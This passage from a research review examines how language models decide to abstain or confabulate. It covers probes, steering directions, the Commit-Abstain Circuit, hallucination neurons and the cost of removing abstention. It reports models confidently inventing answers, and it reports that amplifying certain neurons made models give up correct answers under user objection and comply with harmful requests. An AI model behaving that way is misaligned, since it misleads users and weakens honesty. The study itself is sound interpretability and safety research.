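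Qwen3-1.7B itself gave 235 correct and 402 wrong answers and abstained 147 times, always on post-cutoff questions. It got 156 pre-cutoff questions wrong, 102 of them obscure. For example, it confidently named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft as president of the United States from 1909 to 1913.

Nearly every post-cutoff question mentions a year, and the abstentions almost always opened with "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023" or something similar. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and that the date triggers abstention. The date alone can't explain the abstentions, though, because the model answered 246 post-cutoff questions wrongly instead of abstaining. A probe on its activations separated those questions from the 147 abstentions with 87% accuracy, compared with 77% for a classifier that used only the words of the question. The model's internal processing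 therefore also affects which dated questions lead to abstention.

The three models had nearly the same overall accuracy but differed greatly in how often they abstained:

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 30.0% | 31.9% | 30.6% |
| Correct, before the cutoff | 47.3% | 69.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct, after the cutoff | 19.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| Abstentions among post-cutoff questions not answered correctly | 37.4% (147 of 393) | 55.2% (245 of 444) | 97.5% (475 of 487) |

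Kazei's totals imply that Llama 3.2 3B also abstained on 25 of the 57 questions with earlier dates that it failed to answer correctly. The contrast is clearer on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular entities from Wikidata. Llama abstained on 62.9% of the questions and Qwen3-1.7B on 1.7%, although the two models got almost the same share right (16.4% and 15.6%). The larger Qwen3-4B abstained on 1.6%, so size doesn't explain the difference.

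Some of Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions are doubtful. The grader counted "there is no 2025 film titled *Mickey 17*" as an abstention, but counted a similar denial that Ridley Scott had made a sequel to *Gladiator* as a wrong answer. Both statements are false, and neither is an "I don't know". When a Gemini system with web search regraded the responses, it reclassified 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong answers. This strengthens Kazei's main point, because it leaves Qwen3-1.7B with even fewer real abstentions.

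Kazei also searched the 32,768 latents of an SAE for one that marks confabulations and found none. The latents most active on wrong answers tracked topics, such as film awards, or the wording of the question. Kazei takes this to mean that the model confabulates through its ordinary answering process when it lacks the fact, rather than entering a separate state. But the search covered only the last layer at the last token of the prompt. Gemma's entity latents are active in the middle layers, at the name, so this search would probably have missed a mistaken recognition signal like the one in the Karpathy case. The SAE also accounted for only half the variance in the activations.

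Kazei's evidence for Llama is mainly behavioural. A high abstention rate is consistent with abstaining by default, but also with answering by default with a very sensitive trigger for abstaining. Steering can't distinguish the two because Llama confabulated on only 12 of the post-cutoff questions.

Kazei cites the work on entity latents to group Gemma 2 with Claude 3.5 Haiku as a model that abstains by default, but this grouping is questionable. When Ferrando and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with the known-entity latent, abstention fell only slightly, whereas removing the unknown-entity latent's direction from the weights reduced it a lot. We would expect this if an "unknown" signal triggers abstention. The same model also answered two thirds of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, which would be surprising if it abstained by default.

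### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Lindsey and colleagues followed a few features on a few prompts. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the attention heads and MLPs that affect abstention across thousands of questions. They first needed a number for how far a model leans towards answering, and defined a margin at the last token of the prompt, before the model has produced any text:

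margin = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

The abstaining tokens are 17 words that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as an answering token. If the highest-scoring answering token has a logit of 14.2 and the highest-scoring abstaining token has 12.7, the margin is 1.5, and the answering token is e^1.5 ≈ 4.5 times as probable as the abstaining one. A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model's full response answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

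Nguyen and colleagues measured the margin in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two from each of the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions nobody knows the answer to, such as unsolved problems. SQuAD 2.0 pairs each question with a passage that may not contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several documents, one of which the benchmark sometimes removes.

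The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models' outputs carried information about answerability. But the margin was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The unanswerable questions had no answer, or none in the text provided. The study doesn't cover Kazei's obscure questions, which have answers the model doesn't know.

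Because the residual stream is a sum of what every component writes to it, the margin is a sum too:

margin = constant + sum over components of d·c

Here c is the vector that one attention head or MLP writes at the last token, and d is the difference between the output vectors of the two competing tokens. One KUQ question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, with a margin of 7.94. A single MLP, in layer 19, contributed 8.27 of this, so the other contributions alone would have left the margin slightly below zero. (The benchmark treats this as an open research question. Many people would also have answered yes.)

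#### How the gating works

To find out which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They did this for 72 to 87 candidates per model, chosen because their contributions differed between answerable and unanswerable questions. The model's own weights stayed fixed, and the procedure had three steps:

1. Adjust the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
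2. Starting from those values, continue with an added pressure that pushes every gate towards 1 (fully open).
3. Starting again from the values in step 1, continue with a pressure that pushes every gate towards 0 (closed).

A component is "commitment-promoting" if its gate ends above 0.5 despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate ends below 0.5 despite the pressure to open. If the gate follows the pressure both times, the component is irrelevant. The researchers ran this from ten random starting points and kept the components that had the same role in at least eight runs.

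The components that remain form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which made up between 2.0% (Gemma 3 12B) and 11.8% (Gemma 3 4B) of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. About a quarter of the circuit's components were MLPs and the rest were attention heads. In three of the models, passing four times as many candidates to the gates added at most two components of either kind per model. The circuit's contributions alone had the same sign as the full margin for 88% of questions.

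#### Early and late layers

On unanswerable questions where the model abstained, the running total of contributions across layers still rose towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, then fell sharply. Where the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then fell too little to change the outcome. Commitment-promoting components also tended to come earlier than abstention-promoting ones. On average, there were 2.5 commitment-promoting components for each abstention-promoting one over the first 70% of the layers, and 1.8 over the first 80%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models build up a commitment to answer and then correct it too late and too weakly.

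The models seem to answer by default, though how well this description fits depends on the model. The components that promote abstaining came later in the network than those that promote committing to an answer. The average gap was 14% of the network's depth in Llama 3.1 8B and 13% in Gemma 3 12B, but only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

The names of the two groups are also misleading, because gating sorts components by whether their contribution to the margin is higher on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not by the direction in which they push. Suppose a component contributes 0 on answerable questions and −1 on unanswerable ones, as a good abstention mechanism would. The procedure would label it commitment-promoting, because its contribution is higher on answerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues themselves give the opposite example, a component that pushes towards answering on all questions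 but more strongly on unanswerable ones, and so counts as abstention-promoting.

This probably explains a result they call counterintuitive. Removing the commitment-promoting components turned abstentions into answers on 31.7% of questions, and answers into abstentions on only 3.4%. Some of these components must have been keeping the model from answering. Others do push towards answering, since moderately amplifying the group made the models answer more often. The layer-by-layer totals, which don't use the labels, are therefore better evidence for the early-late pattern than the component counts.

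The errors don't all go in one direction either. These are averages of the ten models' published rates, using the sign of the margin as the decision:

| Benchmark | Answered although unanswerable | Abstained although answerable |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |
| Average | 27% | 29% |

The models abstained when they shouldn't have about as often as they answered when they shouldn't have. On MuSiQue, however, wrongly abstaining was the more common error. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 98% of the unanswerable questions but also on 74% of the answerable ones, so a late correction that is too weak can't be the main problem there. On KUQ the figures were 65% and 29%. The constant b in the formula seems to vary with the kind of prompt even within one model, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku between a conversation and plain text.

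### How training sets the default

The two accounts are compatible if different language models can have different defaults. The evidence suggests that the default comes largely from post-training, the stages that turn a base model into a chat model. When prompted as a base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a sport for Batkin. The "can't answer" features counteracted this tendency only in conversations.

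*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports a direct test comparing models whose fine-tuning differed only in the target responses for unfamiliar questions, meaning those the model had little knowledge about. As test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved towards the mix of target responses for unfamiliar training questions. A model defaults to a guess resembling those responses if they are definite answers, and to abstaining if they are all "I don't know".

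With reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its outputs, the default is whatever earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, a wrong answer costs w, and a guess is right with probability p. Guessing then earns p − (1 − p)w on average, which is more than abstaining if

p > w / (1 + w)

With w = 1, guessing scores better on average than abstaining only if the guess is right more than half the time. With w = 0, any chance of being right is enough. This fits Kirichenko and colleagues' tests of Tülu 3, a series of models built from Llama 3.1, after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage, had already reduced it sharply on questions that lacked a necessary fact, although post-training as a whole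 improved abstention on some other kinds of question.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) also compares versions of one model family, and its results bear on the early-late pattern. The models had to choose between "True", "False" and "Unknown" on questions that often had a definite answer. In Olmo-3-7B, the log-probability of "Unknown" rose sharply only in the last 8 of 33 layers. It rose by 11.7 in a version with supervised fine-tuning, 5.4 in the base model and 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning. This late shift towards abstention was often a mistake. When the experimenters removed the "Unknown" option and asked again, models got between 52.5% and 83.4% of the affected questions right. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 percentage points, so the models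 were responding more to the presence of a third option than to its meaning.

Differences in training could also explain Kazei's results. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers report finding questions the model confidently got wrong and training it to abstain on them, and that the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no equivalent. But the Gemma 2 technical report does mention related training. Ferrando and colleagues quote its statement that the developers included data that "encourage refusals to minimize hallucinations". Gemma's middle position in Kazei's table would fit some abstention training, though the reports don't let us compare how much each model received.

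How often a model abstains depends on the model as well as the training method. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) applied the same methods to several models that take images as well as text, and measured how often they declined to answer when an image lacked the necessary evidence. With supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, which also trains on preferences between responses, the models declined 84% to 95% of the time. With DPO, another preference-based method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 89% of the time, but InternVL3-2B declined only 40% of the time and InternVL3-8B only 31%.

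### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Kazei proposes changing the post-training recipe while keeping the model family fixed. If the recipe sets the default, a Qwen3 base model trained like Llama should abstain on far more than 2% of PopQA questions. The image results are a reason to try this with several base models, to separate the recipe's effect from the starting model's. The order of training may matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained variants of the same models on abstention and safety refusal in sequence. Training on safety first substantially reduced general ability and correct answers, while training on abstention first preserved both. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) offers a finer-grained method. It traces abstention to individual fine-tuning examples and compares deleting them, giving them more weight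 and rewriting their responses.

Changing the recipe would show where the behaviour comes from, but not how the model produces it. To learn how, a researcher would have to remove the recognition signal from questions about familiar names and the unfamiliarity signal from questions about invented ones, keeping both signals within their normal range. If the model then abstained on the familiar names, that would indicate that it abstains by default. If it made up answers about the invented ones, that would indicate that it answers by default. The two signals also need separate directions, because along a single direction from "known" to "unknown", removing recognition is the same change as adding unfamiliarity.

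Che and Li's copying experiment used a single direction of this kind, so its results are only suggestive. Llama 3.1 8B mostly abstained if either the direction or the rest of the prompt indicated an unknown entity. A model that abstains by default would do the same if it needed several signs of recognition before answering. In Gemma 2 2B, changing the direction to "known" usually restored an answer, and changing it to "unknown" usually didn't prevent one, which is closer to answering by default.

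## What an abstention direction represents

Steering and ablation can show that a direction affects abstention, but not what the direction stands for. It could stand for a judgement, meaning an internal value that depends on whether the model has the knowledge to answer. It could stand for a decision, meaning a value that settles whether the response will abstain. Or it could stand only for the opening words of a disclaimer, such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Each possibility makes different predictions:

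| If the direction stands for | its value should separate | and adding it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| a judgement that knowledge is missing | questions the model has the knowledge to answer from those it doesn't, even when it confabulates | more abstention, but only if later layers respond to the judgement |
| a decision not to answer | responses that abstain from responses that don't, whatever their wording | complete abstentions in varied wording |
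| opening words | responses that begin with those words from responses that don't | the opening words, with the same result as typing them in |

A model's judgement that it doesn't know something, its decision to abstain, and the opening words of an abstention usually occur together, so cases where one occurs without another help show which of them a direction represents. A model may make up a university for Oswin Trellevane even though its activations mark his name as unfamiliar, in which case it has made the judgement but not the decision. A response that begins "As of 2024, the film was directed by" and continues with the wrong name has opening words typical of an abstention, although the model hasn't decided to abstain.

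### Four directions in Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei looked for an abstention direction using the 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B abstained on (147) or got wrong (402). The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had produced any text. Kazei's four methods each gave a different direction.

The first was a linear probe that predicts whether the model will abstain or give a wrong answer. It was most accurate at the last layer, at 89.4%. Multiplying the probe's direction by the model's output matrix gives each token a score for how strongly the direction promotes it. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including Chinese ones. Nearly all of the model's abstentions open with "As of", so the probe seems to detect the word the model is about to produce.

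The second method took the difference between the mean activations for abstentions and for wrong answers. This direction lies 63° from the probe's. It also promotes "as", along with words such as "current" and "present". Kazei's explanation is that the difference in means also picks up the questions' topic, since all the abstentions were on questions about recent events. The main steering experiments used the other three directions.

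For the third, Kazei ranked the 32,768 latents of an SAE in three ways: by how strongly the probe direction activated them, by how closely they aligned with it, and by how much more active they were on abstentions than on wrong answers. Only latent 2191 was in the top eight on all three. It was active on every abstention and on 49% of the wrong answers, and it too promotes forms of "as". Another latent, which promotes "Sorry" and "Oops", was active on 97% of abstentions. But adding its direction produced no "Sorry" or "Oops" in 60 responses, at strengths higher than latent 2191 needed to change the opening.

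The fourth method used no abstentions. Kazei adjusted a vector of fixed length to make a list of opening tokens, such as "As" and "There", as probable as possible on half of the wrong answers. The result is an opening-word direction by construction. It lies 50° from latent 2191 and about 77° from the probe direction, which suggests that latent 2191 is mainly an opening-word direction too.

Kazei reports angles of 50° to 81° between the probe, latent and optimised directions. The 81° applies to a probe trained on all 549 questions. The probe that Kazei used for steering, trained only on questions about events after the training cutoff, is about 76° from latent 2191. Two random directions in this model's 2,048-dimensional activation space would be about 89° apart, so the directions are related, but only loosely.

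All three nevertheless made the model open with the same words. Kazei measured this on 201 wrong answers, adding each direction at several strengths:

| Length of the added vector, relative to the activation | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe direction | 22% | 35% | 92% |
| Latent 2191 | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Optimised direction | 54% | 100% | 100% |

The figures are the share of responses that began with an abstention opening. Very different vectors can do this because the first token depends only on how far the activation moves in the directions that promote those openings. Suppose u is the direction of latent 2191, and the probe direction v is

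v = 0.25u + 0.97w

where w is perpendicular to u. Adding 4v moves the activation by 1 along u, the same as adding u itself. If only u mattered, the probe direction would therefore need four times the strength. It needed only about twice as much, which Kazei attributes to w also promoting other openings, such as "There".

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a general version of this argument. For a small steering vector v, the change in the model's output logits is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activation. If J has some vector n for which Jn = 0, then

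J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect on the output. There are infinitely many such vectors, so steering results alone can't show which one the model itself uses.

Their experiments are weaker than the argument. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on five traits, including formality and truthfulness but not abstention. For each trait they compared two vectors found by different methods, and the two had nearly the same effect even when they pointed in very different directions, in one case more than 120° apart. Two partly opposed vectors could also score the same because neither changed the trait much.

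### Forcing the opening words

Steering Qwen3-1.7B towards abstention nearly always changed how its responses began, but most still gave an answer. Asked who directed *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the unmodified model named Luis Llosa. With the probe direction added, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez.

Kazei then tested whether steering does anything beyond changing the first word. On the same 30 questions that the model had got wrong, Kazei left the activations alone and forced the response to start with a chosen word:

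| Change to the model | Responses that ended as abstentions |
|---|---|
| Add the probe direction | 30% |
| Add latent 2191 | 27% to 30% |
| Force "As" | 37% |
| Force "No" | 27% |

Nine abstentions in 30 questions are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 49%, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference. Forcing "No" also made two of the answers correct.

The agreement between steering and forcing is weak evidence that the directions represent only opening words, because the experiment made that agreement nearly inevitable. Kazei added the directions to the output of the model's last layer, at the last token of the prompt. The model uses that output only to compute probabilities for the next token, so the change can affect the rest of the response only through the first word. This would be true of any direction, including one that represented a judgement or a decision.

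In the experiment, about two thirds of the responses continued with an answer after an abstention opening, so the opening doesn't commit this model to abstaining. To find out whether a direction does more than choose the first word, a researcher has to add it at an earlier layer, so that later layers can use it. Kazei did this in Gemma 2 2B, at layer 19 of 26. At strengths up to the length of the activation, 30% to 40% of wrong answers became abstentions, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. But Kazei ran the forced-opening test only on Qwen3-1.7B, so we can't tell how much of the Gemma effect depended on the first word.

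Itai and colleagues took their direction from matched questions about real and fictional entities, so the contrast depends on the question and not on how the model responded. They left out the last layer of Qwen3-4B, noting that Arditi and colleagues had also excluded late layers to avoid directions that merely reflect output tokens. Adding the direction raised abstention and subtracting it lowered it, mostly in the middle layers, while random vectors had no effect. Directions from matched questions also worked better than those from two unrelated sets of questions.

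This is better evidence than Kazei's that some abstention directions represent more than a response's opening words, but it doesn't separate a judgement from a decision, because a question about a fictional novel tends to change both.

### What the question alone predicts

A probe can also succeed for an uninteresting reason. If a model abstains mainly on questions that mention 2025, a probe can predict abstention by detecting the year. Kazei therefore trained classifiers that had no access to the activations. One used the words and word pairs of the question. The others used features such as its length, the year it mentioned, its subject area and its expected difficulty. The probe's margin is its accuracy minus that of the best of these classifiers:

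| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the more common outcome | 73.2% | 53.6% | 91.9% |
| Best classifier without activations | 82.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% |
| Probe on activations | 89.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% |
| Margin (percentage points) | +7.4 | +16.3 | +2.2 |

Qwen's margin over a classifier that used only the question's words was 7.7 points with the original labels but 3.9 with those of the stricter Gemini grader. Llama's margin was within the variation between test splits. However, Llama abstained on so many of these questions that always predicting abstention was right 91.9% of the time, which left little room for a larger margin. With equal numbers of abstentions and other responses, Llama's margin was 18.4 points on PopQA and 25.4 points on TriviaQA.

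A positive margin shows that the activations contain information that simple classifiers can't get from the question. But we would expect a positive margin at the last layer whatever the direction represents, because the model computes its first word from the activation there. Kazei similarly argues that if the model is about to abstain, something in its late activations has to encode that.

Whether an answer will be correct is a better test of a judgement, since nothing guarantees that the model represents it. Kazei removed the abstentions and trained probes to separate correct from wrong answers:

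| Margin over the best classifier without activations (percentage points) | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | +3.3 | +20.8 |
| TriviaQA | +9.4 | +17.7 |

Llama's signal was also more general. Kazei trained probes on one set of questions, tested them on another, and compared them with a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. Llama's probes kept 81% of their advantage over the baseline, while Qwen's and Gemma's did worse than the baseline on average. Llama 3.2 3B therefore seems to encode whether it will be right as well as whether it will abstain. Kazei suggests that it learned to encode whether it will be right because its training to abstain required it. The probes don't show that the model uses this information when it abstains. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering along the direction that separates correct from wrong answers had no consistent effect.

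### Detecting an impossible question without acting on it

The clearest evidence that a model's judgement about a question can diverge from its decision whether to answer comes from questions that break a formal rule. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) used mathematics questions such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined, and code questions such as the result of `(1).startswith("1")`, which raises an error because integers have no `startswith` method. Models sometimes answered "0" to the first and "True" to the second.

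They tested 11 chat models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on 800 questions of each kind, half of them impossible. The method is a modified difference in means:

1. Find the 100 directions along which activations for answerable questions vary the most, and remove the components of every activation along them.
2. Subtract the mean of what remains for answerable questions from the mean for impossible ones, and scale the result to length 1.
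3. Score a new question by the cosine between its remaining activation and this direction.

The first step removes much of the variation in topic and format. The direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.939, and the lowest value for any model and question type was 0.841. Without the first step, the average was 0.907. Difficulty doesn't explain this separation, because the same kind of score separated hard from easy answerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.61. In six models without chat training, the average AUROC on mathematics was about 0.98, so the signal doesn't depend on a model having learned to abstain.

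The models often didn't act on this signal. In the four models that Du and Hu examined most closely, none of the sampled responses to impossible questions was a plain refusal to answer. Some did point out that the question was invalid, which Du and Hu count as the desired behaviour. They computed a second direction from the difference between these responses and the ones that answered anyway. Its average cosine with the first direction was 0.40, so the direction that marks a question as impossible is related to the one that marks how the model will respond, but far from identical. The first direction is also nearly perpendicular to the models' safety refusal direction.

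Du and Hu call this a routing failure, meaning that the model has the information but doesn't connect it to abstention. Their steering results support this. They added the direction on answerable questions, subtracted it on impossible questions that the model had flagged as invalid, and measured how many more responses switched than with a random direction. In Mistral 7B, adding the direction made an extra 33% of mathematics responses and 35% of code responses treat the question as invalid. Subtracting it made an extra 38% and 44% answer an impossible question. In the other three models, the effect was often weaker or appeared only when adding or only when subtracting, especially on mathematics, where strong steering tended to degrade the text. Language models did much of the labelling, and the first author checked uncertain cases but not every response.

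The direction rarely produced phrases such as "I cannot" or "I do not know". In 47 of the 48 comparisons where this was measurable, the increase was 5 points or less. The direction is therefore unlikely to represent opening words, as latent 2191 in Qwen3-1.7B does.

Whether this carries over to missing knowledge is much less certain. A model can work out from the question that cot(−540°) is undefined, but nothing in a question about an obscure botanist shows whether the model has the answer. Du and Hu's closest test used questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. Adding the direction had a smaller effect there (4 to 24 points). They couldn't measure the effect of subtracting it because the models almost never pointed out that the answer was missing.

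### Whether confabulation has its own signal

Kazei searched one SAE for a signal that appears whenever a model confabulates but not when it answers from knowledge, and found none. Such a signal would be useful for catching false answers. The latent that came closest responds to words about winning awards. It was active on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones because the model did badly on questions about old film prizes.

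*Contrastive Projection* (2026) gives some support to Kazei's view that a model confabulates by answering as it ordinarily would, but without the fact. It compares a model's activations on prompts that differ only in whether a name is real or fictional, and converts the difference into tokens. The real names added facts, such as "alternating current" for Tesla and "radioactivity" for Curie. The fictional names added only fragments of the names themselves.

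Ferrando and colleagues did find a latent that predicts errors, but in a different model and layer. It was in layer 13 of 18 in the chat version of Gemma 2B, from the generation before Gemma 2. They removed the questions the model abstained on and compared correct with wrong answers about films, cities and songs. They left out basketball players because the model abstained on almost all questions about them. They took activations from a token after the question and just before the answer, then chose the latent whose activity differed most reliably between correct and wrong answers across all three types.

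This latent separated wrong from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.732, which leaves many errors undetected. On ordinary text, it activates on passages about undisclosed or undetermined facts, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". The latent thus looks more like a signal that information is missing than a signal for making something up. The model answered anyway, as Du and Hu's models did with impossible questions. Ferrando and colleagues didn't compare the latent's predictions with predictions from the question alone, so the latent may partly reflect which questions are hard.

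#### Hallucination neurons

The most ambitious claim of this kind concerns individual neurons, the units inside a model's MLPs. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is false. They studied six chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. To find the neurons, they asked each model trivia questions ten times, and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong without abstaining. They measured each neuron's contribution at the tokens of the answer itself:

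contribution = (length of the vector the neuron writes) / (length of the MLP's whole output)

Gao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushed most neurons' weights to zero. They call the neurons that kept a positive weight H-Neurons.

On new trivia questions, the classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about invented things, accuracy was 72% to 97% for five of the models but only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, worse than random neurons. Gao and colleagues describe the results as consistent across these settings, but those for Llama 3.1 8B were not.

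Their readings come from the answer as the model writes it, whereas Kazei and Ferrando et al. used activations from before the answer. The results are compatible, because a signal might not appear until the model starts to name something false. Kazei acknowledges the limit of using only activations from before the answer, and cites earlier work that found information about truthfulness concentrated at the answer tokens.

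The neurons don't seem to be specific to confabulation, though. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by up to 3, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, give up a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. Reducing the activations had the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a general tendency to comply, which would mean the neurons represent something closer to a decision to answer than a signal that an answer is false. The neurons' activations also predicted false answers in the corresponding base models, so the neurons probably formed before chat training.

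Two later studies raise doubts about how general and how specific the neurons are. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six domains on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 when they applied a classifier to a different domain. Part of this drop probably reflects differences between the tasks, some of which have little to do with confabulation. In two of them, the model labeled the sentiment of financial news or decided whether code had a security flaw, and a wrong answer counted as a hallucination.

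Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the method, still on factual questions, with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. The neurons again predicted false answers, with an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia and 0.974 on biomedical questions in the standard model. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted explicit abstentions as incorrect, so their classifiers may have partly detected abstention.

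They also found that the choice of neurons was largely arbitrary, although the signal itself is real. Of the 22 neurons selected in the standard model across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some unselected neuron, and none was selected for all three sets. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps only one, and slightly different training data can change which one it keeps.

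Suppressing the neurons had little effect. In the standard model, it lowered trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues take the statistically significant drop as confirming that the neurons affect the model's answers. But if the neurons caused confabulation, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, or left it unchanged by turning false answers into abstentions.

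Models give false answers for different reasons, so a single signal for all false answers is unlikely. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) found different internal patterns on two benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the pattern suggested that the model did too little to check misleading premises. On NQ-Open, a set of ordinary factual questions, it suggested poor coordination between the parts of the model that retrieve facts. A model that repeats a popular misconception has usually learned it from its training data, so its answer is a hallucination but not a confabulation, and a signal for missing knowledge wouldn't detect it.

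## What happens when abstention is weakened or removed

When a model stops abstaining, it answers correctly if it has learned the fact and confabulates if it hasn't. Most experiments on abstention directions report only how many abstentions disappear, so their results don't separate correct answers from confabulations.

### Counting the cost

Suppose a researcher removes a direction from a model and repeats a set of questions. Among the questions on which the original model abstained, W now get a wrong answer, C now get a correct one, and the rest are still abstentions. The change may also damage the model's other answers, so let L be the number of questions that the original model answered correctly and the modified one doesn't. The hallucination cost is

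W wrong answers, set against C − L correct answers gained

If W = 30, C = 8 and L = 3, the user gets 5 more correct answers, but 30 honest abstentions become confabulations.

A fall in the abstention rate doesn't measure this harm. Two models might each abstain on all of 100 questions before the change and on only 40 after it. One might now answer 50 wrongly and 10 correctly, and the other 10 wrongly and 50 correctly. Both abstention rates fall by 60 percentage points, although the first model has become much less reliable and the second much more useful. The fall also leaves out L, because the model never abstained on the questions L counts.

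Whether 30 wrong answers are too many for 5 correct ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) express as a scoring penalty in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, and they want benchmarks to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, an abstention would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose w = t/(1 − t) points. With this penalty, the break-even condition for guessing, p > w/(1 + w), becomes p > t. The penalty is 0 at t = 0, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, 1 at t = 0.5, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, and 3 at t = 0.75.

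The same rule applies to removing abstention. If the model's other answers stay the same, the score rises only if the accuracy of the answers it now gives instead of abstaining, C/(C + W), is above t.

### Steering and removing the entity latents

Ferrando and colleagues tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities. They steered the model with the two latents they had found in the base model, at the last token of the entity's name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. In a separate version of the model, they orthogonalised the weights so that no layer could write the unknown-entity latent's direction. They counted a response as an abstention if it contained one of a list of stock phrases.

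Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention to almost 100% for all four types of entity. Steering with the known-entity latent lowered abstention slightly, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights lowered it a lot. The steering vectors were about twice as long as the activations they changed, and a change that large could alter the output whatever its direction, so Ferrando and colleagues also plotted the average result of steering with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. That comparison is a control only for the steering, and a matching control for the removal would remove random directions from the weights.

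The unmodified model abstained on 33% of Che and Li's questions about unknown entities, so removing every abstention would add at most about 33 answers per 100 questions. Nearly all of them would be wrong, because Ferrando and colleagues called an entity unknown only if the base model got all its attributes wrong. In one of their examples, the model abstained on a question about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when steered with the known-entity latent. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly named a random sport for Michael Batkin.

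For these questions, a fall in the abstention rate is a fair estimate of W. It gives no information about L and little about C, because the questions were chosen so that the model would know few of the answers.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, removing the unknown-entity direction lowered abstention, but steering with the known-entity latent did not. The chat version of Llama abstained so often on unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues added a test on known ones. The experiment counted only abstentions. A count of right and wrong answers would have been especially useful for known entities, because those are the questions the model is most likely to answer correctly when it doesn't abstain.

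Counting stock phrases can mislead, as one example shows. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B has no information about Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player in the dataset. Asked where he was born, it answered "Berlin, Germany". Steering towards abstention at a strength of 200 to 400 made it abstain. At 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 800 it called him Leo Barnhart. Strong steering towards abstention can therefore make the model confabulate, but a search for stock phrases would show only that it hadn't abstained.

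### Subtracting directions in Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei counted right and wrong answers on three groups of 30 questions: those Qwen3-1.7B had answered correctly, those it had answered wrongly and those on which it had abstained. Kazei subtracted a direction at the last token of the prompt, after the last layer, and Qwen3-1.7B again graded the responses.

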